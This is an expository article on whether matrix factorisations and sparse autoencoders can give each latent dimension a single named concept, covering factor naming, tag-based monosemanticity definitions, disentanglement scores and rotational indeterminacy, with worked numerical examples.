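# Monosemantic latent factors: can a learned factorisation give each dimension one named concept?

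## What is a latent factor, and why does it come without a name?

A latent factor is a dimension that matrix factorisation, a statistical method, learns from a table of data. Factorisation approximates a large table by the product of two smaller ones, and the factors are the dimensions that the two smaller tables share. They are called "latent" because nobody measures them directly. The method infers them from columns that tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists were using a closely related method, factor analysis, on test scores and ratings in the first half of the twentieth century. People now also use factorisation to sort documents by subject, recommend films, represent the meanings of words and summarise the activity of genes.

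Many of these uses need only good predictions. Others need the factors to mean something, and for those it would be convenient if one factor stood for horror films, another for romances, and neither for anything else. A factor that stands for only one concept is called monosemantic. Factorisation does not guarantee monosemantic factors, and because its output is only numbers, people have to name the factors themselves.

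### Rebuilding a table from two smaller ones

Suppose that three documents contain four words this many times:

| | dough | oven | price | loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Document 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Call this table A. Two factors are enough to reproduce it. One small table, Y, links the factors to the words:

| Y | dough | oven | price | loan |
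|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The other, X, links the same factors to the documents:

| X | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A row of Y lists one factor's weight on each word, called its loading on that word. The corresponding row of X shows how much of that factor each document contains. To rebuild the count of "price" in document 3, we multiply the document's amount of each factor by that factor's loading on "price" and add the products, which gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The same calculation gives the other eleven entries.

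Chen and Veloso (2020), in *Paying down metadata debt*, write this as A ≈ X'Y. If A has m rows and n columns and there are k factors, then X is k by m and Y is k by n. The prime means that the rows of X are turned into columns. The product only approximates A because real data never fit exactly. A program searches for the X and Y that bring the product close to A, often by making the sum of squared errors small. X and Y can be much smaller than A. For 10,000 documents, 50,000 words and 100 factors, A has 500 million entries, while X and Y have 6 million between them.

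Readers can tell that factor 1 is about baking and factor 2 about borrowing because they know what dough and loans are. If we replaced the four headings with w1 to w4, the program would return exactly the same X and Y, but no reader could tell what either factor concerns. The order of the factors is also arbitrary, and other pairs of tables would rebuild A just as exactly, which is a separate problem.

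### What the factors are in four fields

A topic model factorises a full-size version of the table above. A lecture handout from UC San Diego describes a table of documents by words, approximated by a table of topic weights times a table of topics. Each factor is a topic, and its loadings are large for the words that appear often in that topic.

In a recommender system, the rows of the matrix are viewers, the columns are films, and the entries are star ratings, most of them missing. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) first accounts for the averages. If the mean rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars higher than the average film, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average viewer, then the starting guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The factors, typically 20 to 100 of them, account for the remaining differences,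 which are due to taste. Each film has a score on each factor, and each viewer has a number for how much they like films that score high on it. The model multiplies these two numbers for each factor and adds the products to the starting guess.

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which a small neural network learns by predicting which words occur near which. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that the popular program word2vec, in its usual setting, implicitly factorises a table whose rows are words and whose columns are neighbouring words. Each entry is the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs together than chance would predict, minus a constant. The equality is exact only if the lists are long enough to rebuild the table perfectly; at ordinary lengths, the program fits frequent pairs better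 than rare ones. Another method, GloVe, implicitly factorises the logarithms of the raw pair counts, according to *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018). Each position in the list is a factor, and it need not correspond to anything a speaker would recognise.

Biologists factorise tables of gene activity across tissue samples. As Stein-O'Brien, Arora and colleagues (2018) explain in *Enter the Matrix*, they hope that each factor corresponds to one biological process. Its loadings then show which genes take part, and its sample weights show where the process is active. A gene may load heavily on several factors, as it should, because genes work in more than one pathway.

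### Reading a name off the top loadings

People usually name a factor by looking at the columns with the highest loadings (and the lowest, if loadings can be negative) and asking what they share. Koren and colleagues did this with the film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition. Their first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. As Koren and colleagues write, anyone who knows the films can see clear meaning in these factors. But their description of the first factor combines genre, seriousness, and the audience's sex and age, so it describes a recognisable range of films rather than one concept. They also allow that some factors will be "completely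 uninterpretable".

A group of words can have a high average value on a dimension without being linked to it, because the whole vocabulary may average about as high. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and compared them with 110 word categories compiled by people. Words for jobs averaged about 0.38 on dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37. On dimension 57, the job words averaged 0.44 and the vocabulary −0.05, which is a real difference.

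The larger danger is that a name makes a mixture look like a thing. J. Scott Armstrong built a case where the right answer was known. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, invented an analyst, Tom Swift, who receives 63 solid metal boxes and has eleven properties of each measured. Five of the properties (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six. Factor analysis gave three factors, which together accounted for about 90% of the variation. Swift called them intensity, shortness and, with some hesitation, compactness. These were the loadings behind "compactness":

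| Property | Loading |
|---|---|
| Thickness | −0.94 |
| Volume | −0.93 |
| Surface area | −0.86 |
| Width | −0.74 |
| Weight | −0.72 |
| Total edge length | −0.70 |

One factor combines two separate dimensions of the box, thickness and width, with quantities computed from them. The name "compactness" makes this easy to miss, because it sounds like a single property of a box. Armstrong's test was hard because volume is a product of lengths, and a factorisation can only add factors together. Using four factors instead of three gave a much better result, with thickness, length and width on separate factors. But Swift had no theory of boxes, so he had no reason to prefer four.

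Factors can also be easy to name when they reflect nothing real. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) factorised random numbers presented as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. Nine factors summarised 71% of the variance, and they found it rather easy to name each one. They named one factor "fascism", with loadings of −0.72 on "sensitive", −0.72 on "democratic" and 0.69 on "responsible". Splitting the sample in half and factorising each half would have shown that the factors were unreliable, but 30 of the 46 published studies that Armstrong and Soelberg surveyed reported no reliability check.

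A factor can pass such a check and still be a mixture, since mixtures can be stable. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele complains in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* that researchers often treat a factor as a single real variable with effects of its own, when the analysis has not established this. In *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, VanderWeele and Batty (2023) prove that when two distinct factors each have their own set of measurements and one influences the other over time, the data in many settings look as though they came from a single factor. Measurements from one moment then cannot distinguish the two cases.

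### Putting names into the table

One remedy is to add tags to the data before the fit. A tag is a label that a person has attached to some of the rows, such as a film's genre or a document's subject. In their work on labelling a large organisation's databases, Chen and Veloso add one column to A for each tag, so that every factor has loadings on tags as well as on ordinary columns. They call the part of Y that holds the tag loadings the tag block and write it Y<sub>t</sub>. They enter a missing tag as a question mark, not a zero, because the tag may apply even though nobody has added it.

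The tag block shows which tags a factor goes with, but it does not ensure that each factor goes with only one. In a toy example, Chen and Veloso applied a standard factorisation with two factors to three databases, one tagged "account", one tagged "transaction" and one untagged. The first factor was "account" minus "transaction", with equal strengths, and the second was the sum of the two. Both factors can now be described with tags, but it is still unclear what concept "account" minus "transaction" would represent.

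### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study neural networks face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long vector of numbers, and the individual numbers (the neurons) seldom have a clear meaning. The tool they commonly use is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that rewrites such a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give one common version in two lines:

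z = ReLU(TopK(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b<sub>pre</sub>) + b<sub>enc</sub>))

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

The first line is the encoder. It shifts the input vector x, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, keeps the K largest results, and sets the rest and any negatives to zero. The output is the sparse code z, and each entry of z is a latent. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each active latent by its own direction, then adds the results and a constant to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as it can. Another version has no fixed K and instead penalises the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero.

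This is a factorisation of the matrix A whose rows are the input vectors, leaving aside the constant. The codes form X, and the decoder's directions are the rows of Y. It differs from the document table in two ways. The encoder computes X from A by a fixed formula, whereas in an ordinary factorisation X can be chosen freely. There are also more factors than columns, often many times more, so the second table is no longer small, and the description is compact because each row uses only a handful of factors. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied an SAE to the output of a factorisation, rewriting the 20 factors of a fashion recommender as 50 latents. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, define a topic model for vectors, in which the expected vector is a weighted sum of topic directions, and derive the penalised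 SAE's training objective from it under stated assumptions. They conclude that latents are better understood as themes that combine to explain an input than as single-concept controls.

A latent's loadings fall on neurons, which have no names themselves, so a row of Y does not show what concept the latent represents. Researchers instead use X to find the texts on which the latent is most active. Since an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, a language model usually reads these texts. It receives texts with high and low values and proposes the concept that the high-value texts share. A model then marks further texts for that concept, and the proposed name is scored by how well the marks agree with the latent's real values. Peng and colleagues report that early SAEs yielded names such as "Arabic text".

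Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a modern counterpart to the 1968 experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the names for latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the real ones. The scores fell close to chance when each word was given new noise every time it appeared, instead of a consistent vector, so the procedure does reject pure noise, whereas Armstrong and Soelberg's search for patterns by eye did not. The random copies still processed real text, and their latents tended to respond to one particular word or a few. A name for such a latent can be quite accurate about the text without revealing anything the network has learned.

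### Where "monosemantic" comes from

The vocabulary predates neural networks. In linguistics, a word is monosemous if it has one meaning and polysemous if it has several related ones, as "paper" can mean a material, a newspaper or an essay. Words that share a form but have unrelated meanings, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money, are homonyms. The distinction matters to people who maintain controlled vocabularies, which are lists of approved terms for catalogues and technical documents, because each term should pick out one concept. The international standard on terminology work had an entry for monosemy by the 2000 edition (ISO, 2000), and the 2022 edition (ISO, 2022) classes monosemy and polysemy as relations between designations and concepts. A designation is a sign that stands for a concept, which ISO's *Terminology work and terminology science* (2019) defines as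 a "unit of knowledge created by a unique combination of characteristics".

Neural network researchers borrowed the terms "polysemantic" and "monosemantic" from the study of signs. A polysemantic neuron responds to several concepts, which are usually unrelated, so a linguist might call it homonymous instead. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A monosemantic latent responds to a single concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because their latents seemed to be monosemantic when neurons were not.

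Chen and Veloso applied the linguistic terms to factorisations in a different way. They call a tag monosemic if it is linked to a single factor. For example, when "horror" is linked only to factor 3, the tag is monosemic, but factor 3 is not monosemantic if it also carries "war" and "western".

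## What would make a factor stand for exactly one concept?

Chen and Veloso define their terms for a tag block of zeros and ones, where a 1 means that a factor goes with a tag. A tag is n-semic if its column adds up to n, so a monosemic tag is 1-semic and a polysemic tag has an n above 1. A model is perfectly monosemic if the tag block is the identity matrix, which means that it has as many factors as tags and each factor goes with its own tag and no other.

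Fitted loadings are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so Chen and Veloso also define an approximately monosemic model. Its tag block has ones on the diagonal, no negative entries, and is diagonally dominant, which usually means that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the other entries in its row. A factor with a loading of 1 on "horror" could then have 0.3 on "war" and 0.2 on "western", but not 0.6 on each. This limits how much a factor carries besides its own tag, but not a tag's total loading across factors. A model could still qualify if "horror" were spread over three factors, with a loading of 1 on its own factor and 0.9 on each of the factors for "war" and "western".

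### Factors per tag and tags per factor

Researchers who study neural networks usually count the concepts per neuron, which corresponds to adding up a row of the tag block instead of a column. The two counts can disagree:

| | horror | romance | war | Tags per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factor 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factor 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Factors per tag | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

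"Horror" is 2-semic, even though the two factors that carry it, 1 and 2, have no other tags. Factor 3 carries both "romance" and "war", although each of those tags is monosemic. A whole table can also meet one condition and fail the other. If we delete the "romance" column, every factor has exactly one tag, but "horror" is still 2-semic. If we keep that column and delete factor 2 instead, every tag is monosemic, but factor 3 still carries two.

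We have to delete something because the row sums and the column sums add up to the same total. Suppose there are three factors and three tags, and each factor has exactly one tag. The table then contains three ones, so if two of them are for "horror", either "romance" or "war" has none. Similarly, if each tag has exactly one factor and one factor has two tags, another factor has no tag. With equal numbers of factors and tags, one condition can hold everywhere while the other fails only if some tag has no factor or some factor has no tag.

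In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of three neurons that cover "tiger", one of which also covers "car". A researcher who starts from "tiger" may take that one for a tiger neuron, while a researcher who starts from the neuron will find both tigers and cars. They measured how often starting from the concept and starting from the latents gave different answers in SAEs trained on artificial data, where each concept was a cluster of points and the clusters overlapped. For each concept, they picked the group of latents that matched it best, then looked up which concept best matched that group. In one type of SAE, the lookup returned a different concept for 83% of the concepts whose latents also covered the whole of another concept. It did so for 2.5% of the concepts that lay inside another's region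 and contained none themselves.

### Scoring a partial match

A table of zeros and ones hides how strong each link is. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, scored each neuron by dividing its strongest response to any concept by the sum of its responses to all of them:

r = max<sub>j</sub> h(F<sub>j</sub>) / (δ + Σ<sub>j</sub> max(0, h(F<sub>j</sub>)))

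Here h(F<sub>j</sub>) is the neuron's response when concept j is present alone, at a strength of 1. The sum leaves out negative responses, and the tiny constant δ prevents division by zero if the neuron never responds. A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one concept and 0.1 to each of two others scores 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. Jermyn and colleagues generally called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. A neuron passes only if its responses to all other concepts add up to less than about a thousandth of its strongest response.

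They could compute this score because they had made up the concepts. Each input compressed a few of 512 artificial concepts into 64 numbers, and a small network had to identify which concepts were present and how strongly. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the concepts had one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. The five concepts with two neurons are 2-semic, even though all ten neurons pass the test. The second neuron is useful because when many concepts share a few numbers, one concept can seem faintly present because of the others, and two neurons can distinguish a real case from this interference better than one can. Two factors for one concept may therefore be inconvenient to name without being a fault in the model.

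Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score rows and columns separately. They use artificial images, so they know the quantities that generated each one, such as an object's colour. For each quantity, they train a program to predict it from the learned dimensions, and they record how much each dimension contributes to the prediction. The result is a table of importances with one row per dimension and one column per concept. The disentanglement of dimension i is

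D<sub>i</sub> = 1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> log<sub>K</sub> P<sub>ij</sub>

where K is the number of concepts and P<sub>ij</sub> is the share of the dimension's importance that falls on concept j. The score is 1 if all the importance falls on one concept and 0 if it falls equally on all of them. Completeness is the same calculation for a column, with the number of dimensions as the base of the logarithm. If the importances matched the film table above, factor 3 would have a disentanglement of 0.37, because it is split evenly between two of the three concepts. "Horror" would have a completeness of 0.37, because it is split evenly between two of the three factors. All the other rows and columns would score 1.

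Unlike the simple ratio, this measure depends on how the weaker links are distributed. A dimension with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a disentanglement of 0.42, and one with shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has 0.54, although the ratio is 0.8 for both.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove in *DCI-ES* that if disentanglement and completeness are both 1, and there are as many dimensions as concepts, then each row and each column of the importance table has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. Renumbering the dimensions turns this table into the identity matrix, as in a perfectly monosemantic model. A third score, informativeness, measures only how accurately the dimensions together predict the concepts. It can be perfect when the other two are not, so accurate predictions from a set of dimensions are no evidence that any one of them stands for a single concept. In one of their examples,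 every dimension is a mixture that contains the same amount of information about every concept. A linear formula recovers all the concepts exactly, but disentanglement is 0.

Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on 200,000 computer-drawn images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and in the amounts of red, green and blue. The results depended partly on the program used for prediction. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, had an average disentanglement of 0.67 with a linear predictor and 0.86 with one that could also use curved relationships.

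The angle around the teapot is a clear concept with an ordinary name, but none of the four models compared represented it on a single dimension. An ordinary factor cannot represent the angle alone because the angle is circular, so 0° and 360° give the same view, while a single dimension has two separate ends. The models spread the angle over several dimensions, some of which resembled its sine or cosine, and even the best model used three.

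### What the whole set of factors has to do

Every factor in a model could be monosemantic even if half the concepts had no factor. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, therefore set criteria for the whole set of latents in an SAE, which they want to use as the units of explanations. Four of their five criteria together require a one-to-one match between units and concepts. Each unit should stand for one concept (monosemanticity), no concept should have more than one unit (non-redundancy), every concept should have a unit (completeness), and no unit should be dead, meaning that it never becomes meaningfully active.

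Their fifth criterion is that only a few units should be active on any one input. A model could match units to concepts perfectly and still explain one film rating as the sum of a thousand named contributions, too many for anyone to follow.

The three vocabularies overlap, and they use "completeness" for different things:

| Question | Tag blocks | Disentanglement research | SAE criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
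| Does each factor carry only one concept? | no term | disentanglement | monosemanticity |
| Does each concept have only one factor? | monosemic tag | completeness | non-redundancy |
| Do the factors cover every concept? | no tag with n = 0 | informativeness | completeness |
| Is every factor in use? | no term | unused dimensions get little weight | no dead units |
| Are only a few factors active at once? | no term | no term | per-input sparsity |

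A factor without a tag may still be active on many films and stand for something missing from the list of tags, such as a particular director's style. A tag block can show that a factor matches none of the listed concepts, but only the other table, X, can show whether the factor is in use or dead.

Zhang and Wang also point out that the number of units has to suit the number of concepts. If there are too few units, some concepts have no unit or some units represent more than one concept. If there are too many, some units are dead or several represent the same concept. The same constraint applied to the film table, but there we could count the tags. Nobody knows how many concepts a layer of a language model uses, and the number depends on how finely we divide them.

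Evaluating a whole model also requires combining the scores for its individual factors. A plain average gives a factor that hardly ever matters as much weight as one that contributes to every prediction. Eastwood and Williams instead weight each dimension by its total importance. Zhang and Wang want evaluators to look separately at the latents that account for the largest share of activity, because misnaming one of these distorts many more explanations.

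### Compound factors and factors with two ends

Suppose a film factor loads strongly on the tags "children's" and "animation". It fails the test for a monosemantic factor because it has two tags. If the tag list had combined them into a single tag, "children's animation", the same factor would pass.

We cannot tell from the tag block alone whether this factor stands for a combination or a mixture. A combination would be high only for films that are both animated and for children, while a mixture would be high for any film that is either, and highest for those that are both. To find out, we can look in X at the films with only one of the tags, such as an animated war documentary for adults and a live-action film about a talking pig. If both score low, the factor stands for one fairly narrow kind of film, and "children's animation" is a good name for it. If both score fairly high, the factor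 adds two concepts together, even though the compound name suggests only one.

Factors with negative loadings raise another difficulty, because their score depends on how a measure handles negative values. Chen and Veloso's factor for "account" minus "transaction" would score a perfect 1 on the ratio used by Jermyn and colleagues, which ignores negative values. They designed it for neurons, where a negative response generally means that the neuron is inactive. Eastwood and Williams use the absolute value of each weight. If the factor's two equal and opposite loadings were the weights, importance would be split evenly between the only two concepts, and disentanglement would be 0, the worst possible score. The definition of an approximately monosemic model rules the factor out because one entry is negative.

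A factor with two ends can still stand for one concept. A factor that runs from sad films to happy ones could reasonably be called mood, because happier films are generally less sad. Accounts and transactions are not opposites in this way, so a database containing both would score about zero on the subtraction, as would one containing neither. A name for a two-ended factor should explain why a middle score means the same thing for everything that gets one.

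Some researchers avoid the question by naming each end separately. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's two ends as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. This standard is more lenient than one concept per neuron, because a neuron with two unrelated ends counts as two clean poles.

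### One tag with two meanings

Suppose some datasets tagged "football" have columns for touchdowns and yards, and others have columns for penalties and corner kicks. A good factorisation will probably produce two factors, one for the American game and one for soccer, because the two sets of columns rarely occur together. "Football" is then 2-semic because the tag is ambiguous, not because the factors are flawed.

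A perfectly monosemic model can contain polysemantic factors if its tags are ambiguous. For example, if we required the tag "football" to be monosemic, we could end up with one factor for both sports called football. The tag block would look perfect, with one tag for the factor and one factor for the tag, but only because the two concepts share a word. Chen and Veloso note that tags collected from many people are often inconsistent and need standardising.

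*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron stands for one concept if the concept is the name, but two if the concept is the thing named.

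They also use a weaker standard for such cases, which is whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can therefore have several meanings across a large collection of texts but only one in almost every particular use, much as the word "bank" has several meanings but is seldom ambiguous in a sentence. This may be enough to understand one output, but it does not give the neuron a name that holds everywhere, as a named dimension requires.

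### A coherent factor without a word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently. Their best evidence is a study in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human players lacked, then taught them to four top grandmasters. People could learn these concepts even though they had no names, so a factor we have no word for may still stand for a single concept.

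An existing word can also mislead because it almost fits. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new word, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet described.

Zhang and colleagues show how such a difference can go unnoticed. They examined 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that stand for the first letter of a word. Only 5% of the latents they picked out for a letter roughly matched it. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and its concept was roughly "this letter near the start". A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 out of 1 on held-out examples, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The latent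 is a poor match for "b" when measured against the 26 letters, but it looks much more like a single concept when a phrase describes its actual pattern.

The best-known polysemantic neuron is now part of the same argument. It is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence and that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and a car seen at an angle both have. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the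 neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

These extra cases are the best support for the new name, because someone who thought of the neuron as "V shapes" would expect it to respond to a pool table, unlike someone who thought of it as "cats or cars". Other examples in the essay are harder to accept as single concepts. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each pattern is related to the one before, but the first and last have little in common. Linguists would call a word with such a history polysemous. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

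In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) group a neuron's activity into "modes" and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one, and several. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A yes-or-no classification would put it in the same category as a neuron divided equally between two topics.

If phrases count as names, they need some limit, because a phrase with enough uses of "or" could describe any neuron. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and a concept as a characteristic that can be described in ordinary language. But "a cat's face or the front of a car" is also a description in ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a limit based on how words survive. A word for the exact position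 of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and a word like "thing" applies to too much to be informative. By this standard, a good name for a factor is short enough to reuse and narrow enough to exclude most cases.

A phrase can meet this standard even when no single word does. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata describing a neuron for feeling righteous when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive one. English has no word for this feeling, but most people will recognise it.

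### How the vocabulary decides

The verdict can change with the vocabulary even when every tag is clear and every factor is coherent. Take two film factors, one for slasher films and one for ghost stories, and compare them with three lists of tags:

| List of tags | Tags on the slasher factor | Tags on the ghost factor | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| horror | 1 | 1 | "horror" has two factors |
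| slasher, ghost story | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| summer-camp slasher, suburban slasher, haunted house, haunted doll | 2 | 2 | each factor has two tags |

The factors are identical in all three rows. Suppose a factor goes with a broad tag exactly when it goes with at least one of the narrower tags the broad tag is split into. Then splitting the tag never lowers the number of tags per factor, and no narrower tag has more factors than the broad tag had. A finer vocabulary therefore makes tags look more monosemic and factors look less monosemantic, and a coarser one does the opposite.

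Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to. The examples that activate a neuron also form a set, so every neuron has exactly one concept and is polysemantic only relative to the concepts that people have words for. Every factor would be monosemantic in a language with a word for every possible set of films, and almost none would be in a language with words only for individual films.

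Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. Once the set is fixed, a factor either matches one of its concepts or does not, so people who disagree about the set can still agree about the match. The set is most useful as a test if it is chosen before anyone looks at the factors. Armstrong and Soelberg could name a factor found in random numbers "fascism" because they chose the name after seeing the loadings. Tags that people attached before the factors were fitted make it harder to invent a name to suit the result.

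Peng and colleagues think SAEs are best used to find concepts that nobody thought to list. A list made in advance is of little help for this, so each factor has to be named after the model is fitted, and the name needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to choose it.

Some factors will not match a single concept in any reasonable vocabulary. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles. Tags such as "person" and "place", or finer ones, would separate the two. A tag broad enough to cover both, such as "proper name", would also cover many thousands of names that the latent does not respond to.

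## Can the data alone decide which factors are found?

Naming a factor is useful only if others who analyse the same data find the same factor. A plain factorisation doesn't guarantee this, because for any table of data, infinitely many sets of factors fit equally well.

### Mixing factors without changing the fit

Take any k-by-k matrix M that has an inverse. Replace Y with MY, so that each new factor is a weighted sum of the old ones, and replace X with (M⁻¹)'X. The new pair rebuilds the same table:

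((M⁻¹)'X)'(MY) = X'M⁻¹MY

= X'Y

For the baking and borrowing factors, let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). One new factor is then the sum of the old two, and the other is baking minus borrowing:

| New Y | dough | oven | price | loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

| New X | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
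| Difference | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The count of "price" in document 3 is still 1.5 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 5, and the other eleven entries are also unchanged. Chen and Veloso prove the general result as a lemma and call M a gauge, the physicists' term for a choice that changes how a system is described but nothing measurable. Their puzzling factor, "account" minus "transaction", is a mixture of this kind. Adding it to their other factor leaves only "account", and subtracting it leaves only "transaction", so tags can help to choose M.

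More data would not help, since M and its inverse cancel whatever the table contains. With 100 factors, M has 10,000 entries to choose. The data determine which weighted sums of the factors are available, but not which of them should count as factors. Whether a tag or a word is monosemic therefore depends on M. For example, "loan" loaded on only one of the two factors before the change, with loadings of 0 and 3, but loads on both after it, with loadings of 3 and −3.

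Programs still return a definite answer because they follow a convention. The standard factorisation that Chen and Veloso started from requires the factors to be at right angles and ranks them by how much of the table they account for. That usually leaves one solution, but there is no reason to expect concepts to be at right angles. Many recommender systems instead penalise the squared size of the numbers in X and Y. This discourages stretching the factors but doesn't rule out any rotation, because rotations preserve squared lengths.

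### Rotation to simple structure

Factor analysts have dealt with this freedom since the 1930s. Suppose that four school tests have these loadings on two factors, before and after we turn the axes by 45 degrees and reverse one of them:

| Test | Factor 1 before | Factor 2 before | Factor 1 after | Factor 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
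| Addition | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Fractions | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |

Both versions imply the same correlations between the tests. The version on the left suggests a general ability plus a contrast between words and numbers, while the one on the right suggests a verbal ability and a numerical one. Psychologists had a similar disagreement about real test scores, which the fit to the data could not resolve. Charles Spearman explained the scores mainly by one general factor, while Louis Thurstone rotated the factors to obtain several separate abilities.

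Thurstone's rule was to prefer simple structure, in which each test has large loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. Henry Kaiser's varimax method (1958) turned this rule into a calculation that selects the rotation in which the squared loadings on each factor vary most. In the example, every squared loading is 0.36 before the rotation, so their variance is zero. After the rotation, each factor has two squared loadings of 0.72 and two of 0, with a variance of about 0.13. Other methods allow the factors to correlate, which is more realistic for abilities.

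Simple structure makes factors easier to name, but varimax returns the rotation that best fits its criterion for simple structure even when every real cause affects every test. Proving that the factors match the real causes requires an assumption about how the data arose. If that assumption determines the factors except for their order and scale, they are identifiable.

### Anchor words

A document cannot contain a negative amount of a topic, so it is natural to assume that X and Y have no negative entries. This rules out a topic like "baking minus borrowing", but it is not enough on its own to determine the factors. If every topic contains a little of every word and every document contains a little of every topic, mixing the topics slightly still leaves all the numbers positive.

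In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden added a condition called separability, which for images requires each part to have a pixel that is lit only when that part is present. They also required the images to show the parts in all their combinations. They tested the factorisation on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. It recovered the 16 limb positions, but some of them contained traces of the torso, which is in every drawing.

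Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) applied separability to text in *Learning Topic Models*. They assume that every topic has an anchor word, which has nonzero probability in that topic and zero probability in every other. In the small table, "dough" is an anchor word for baking and "loan" is one for borrowing.

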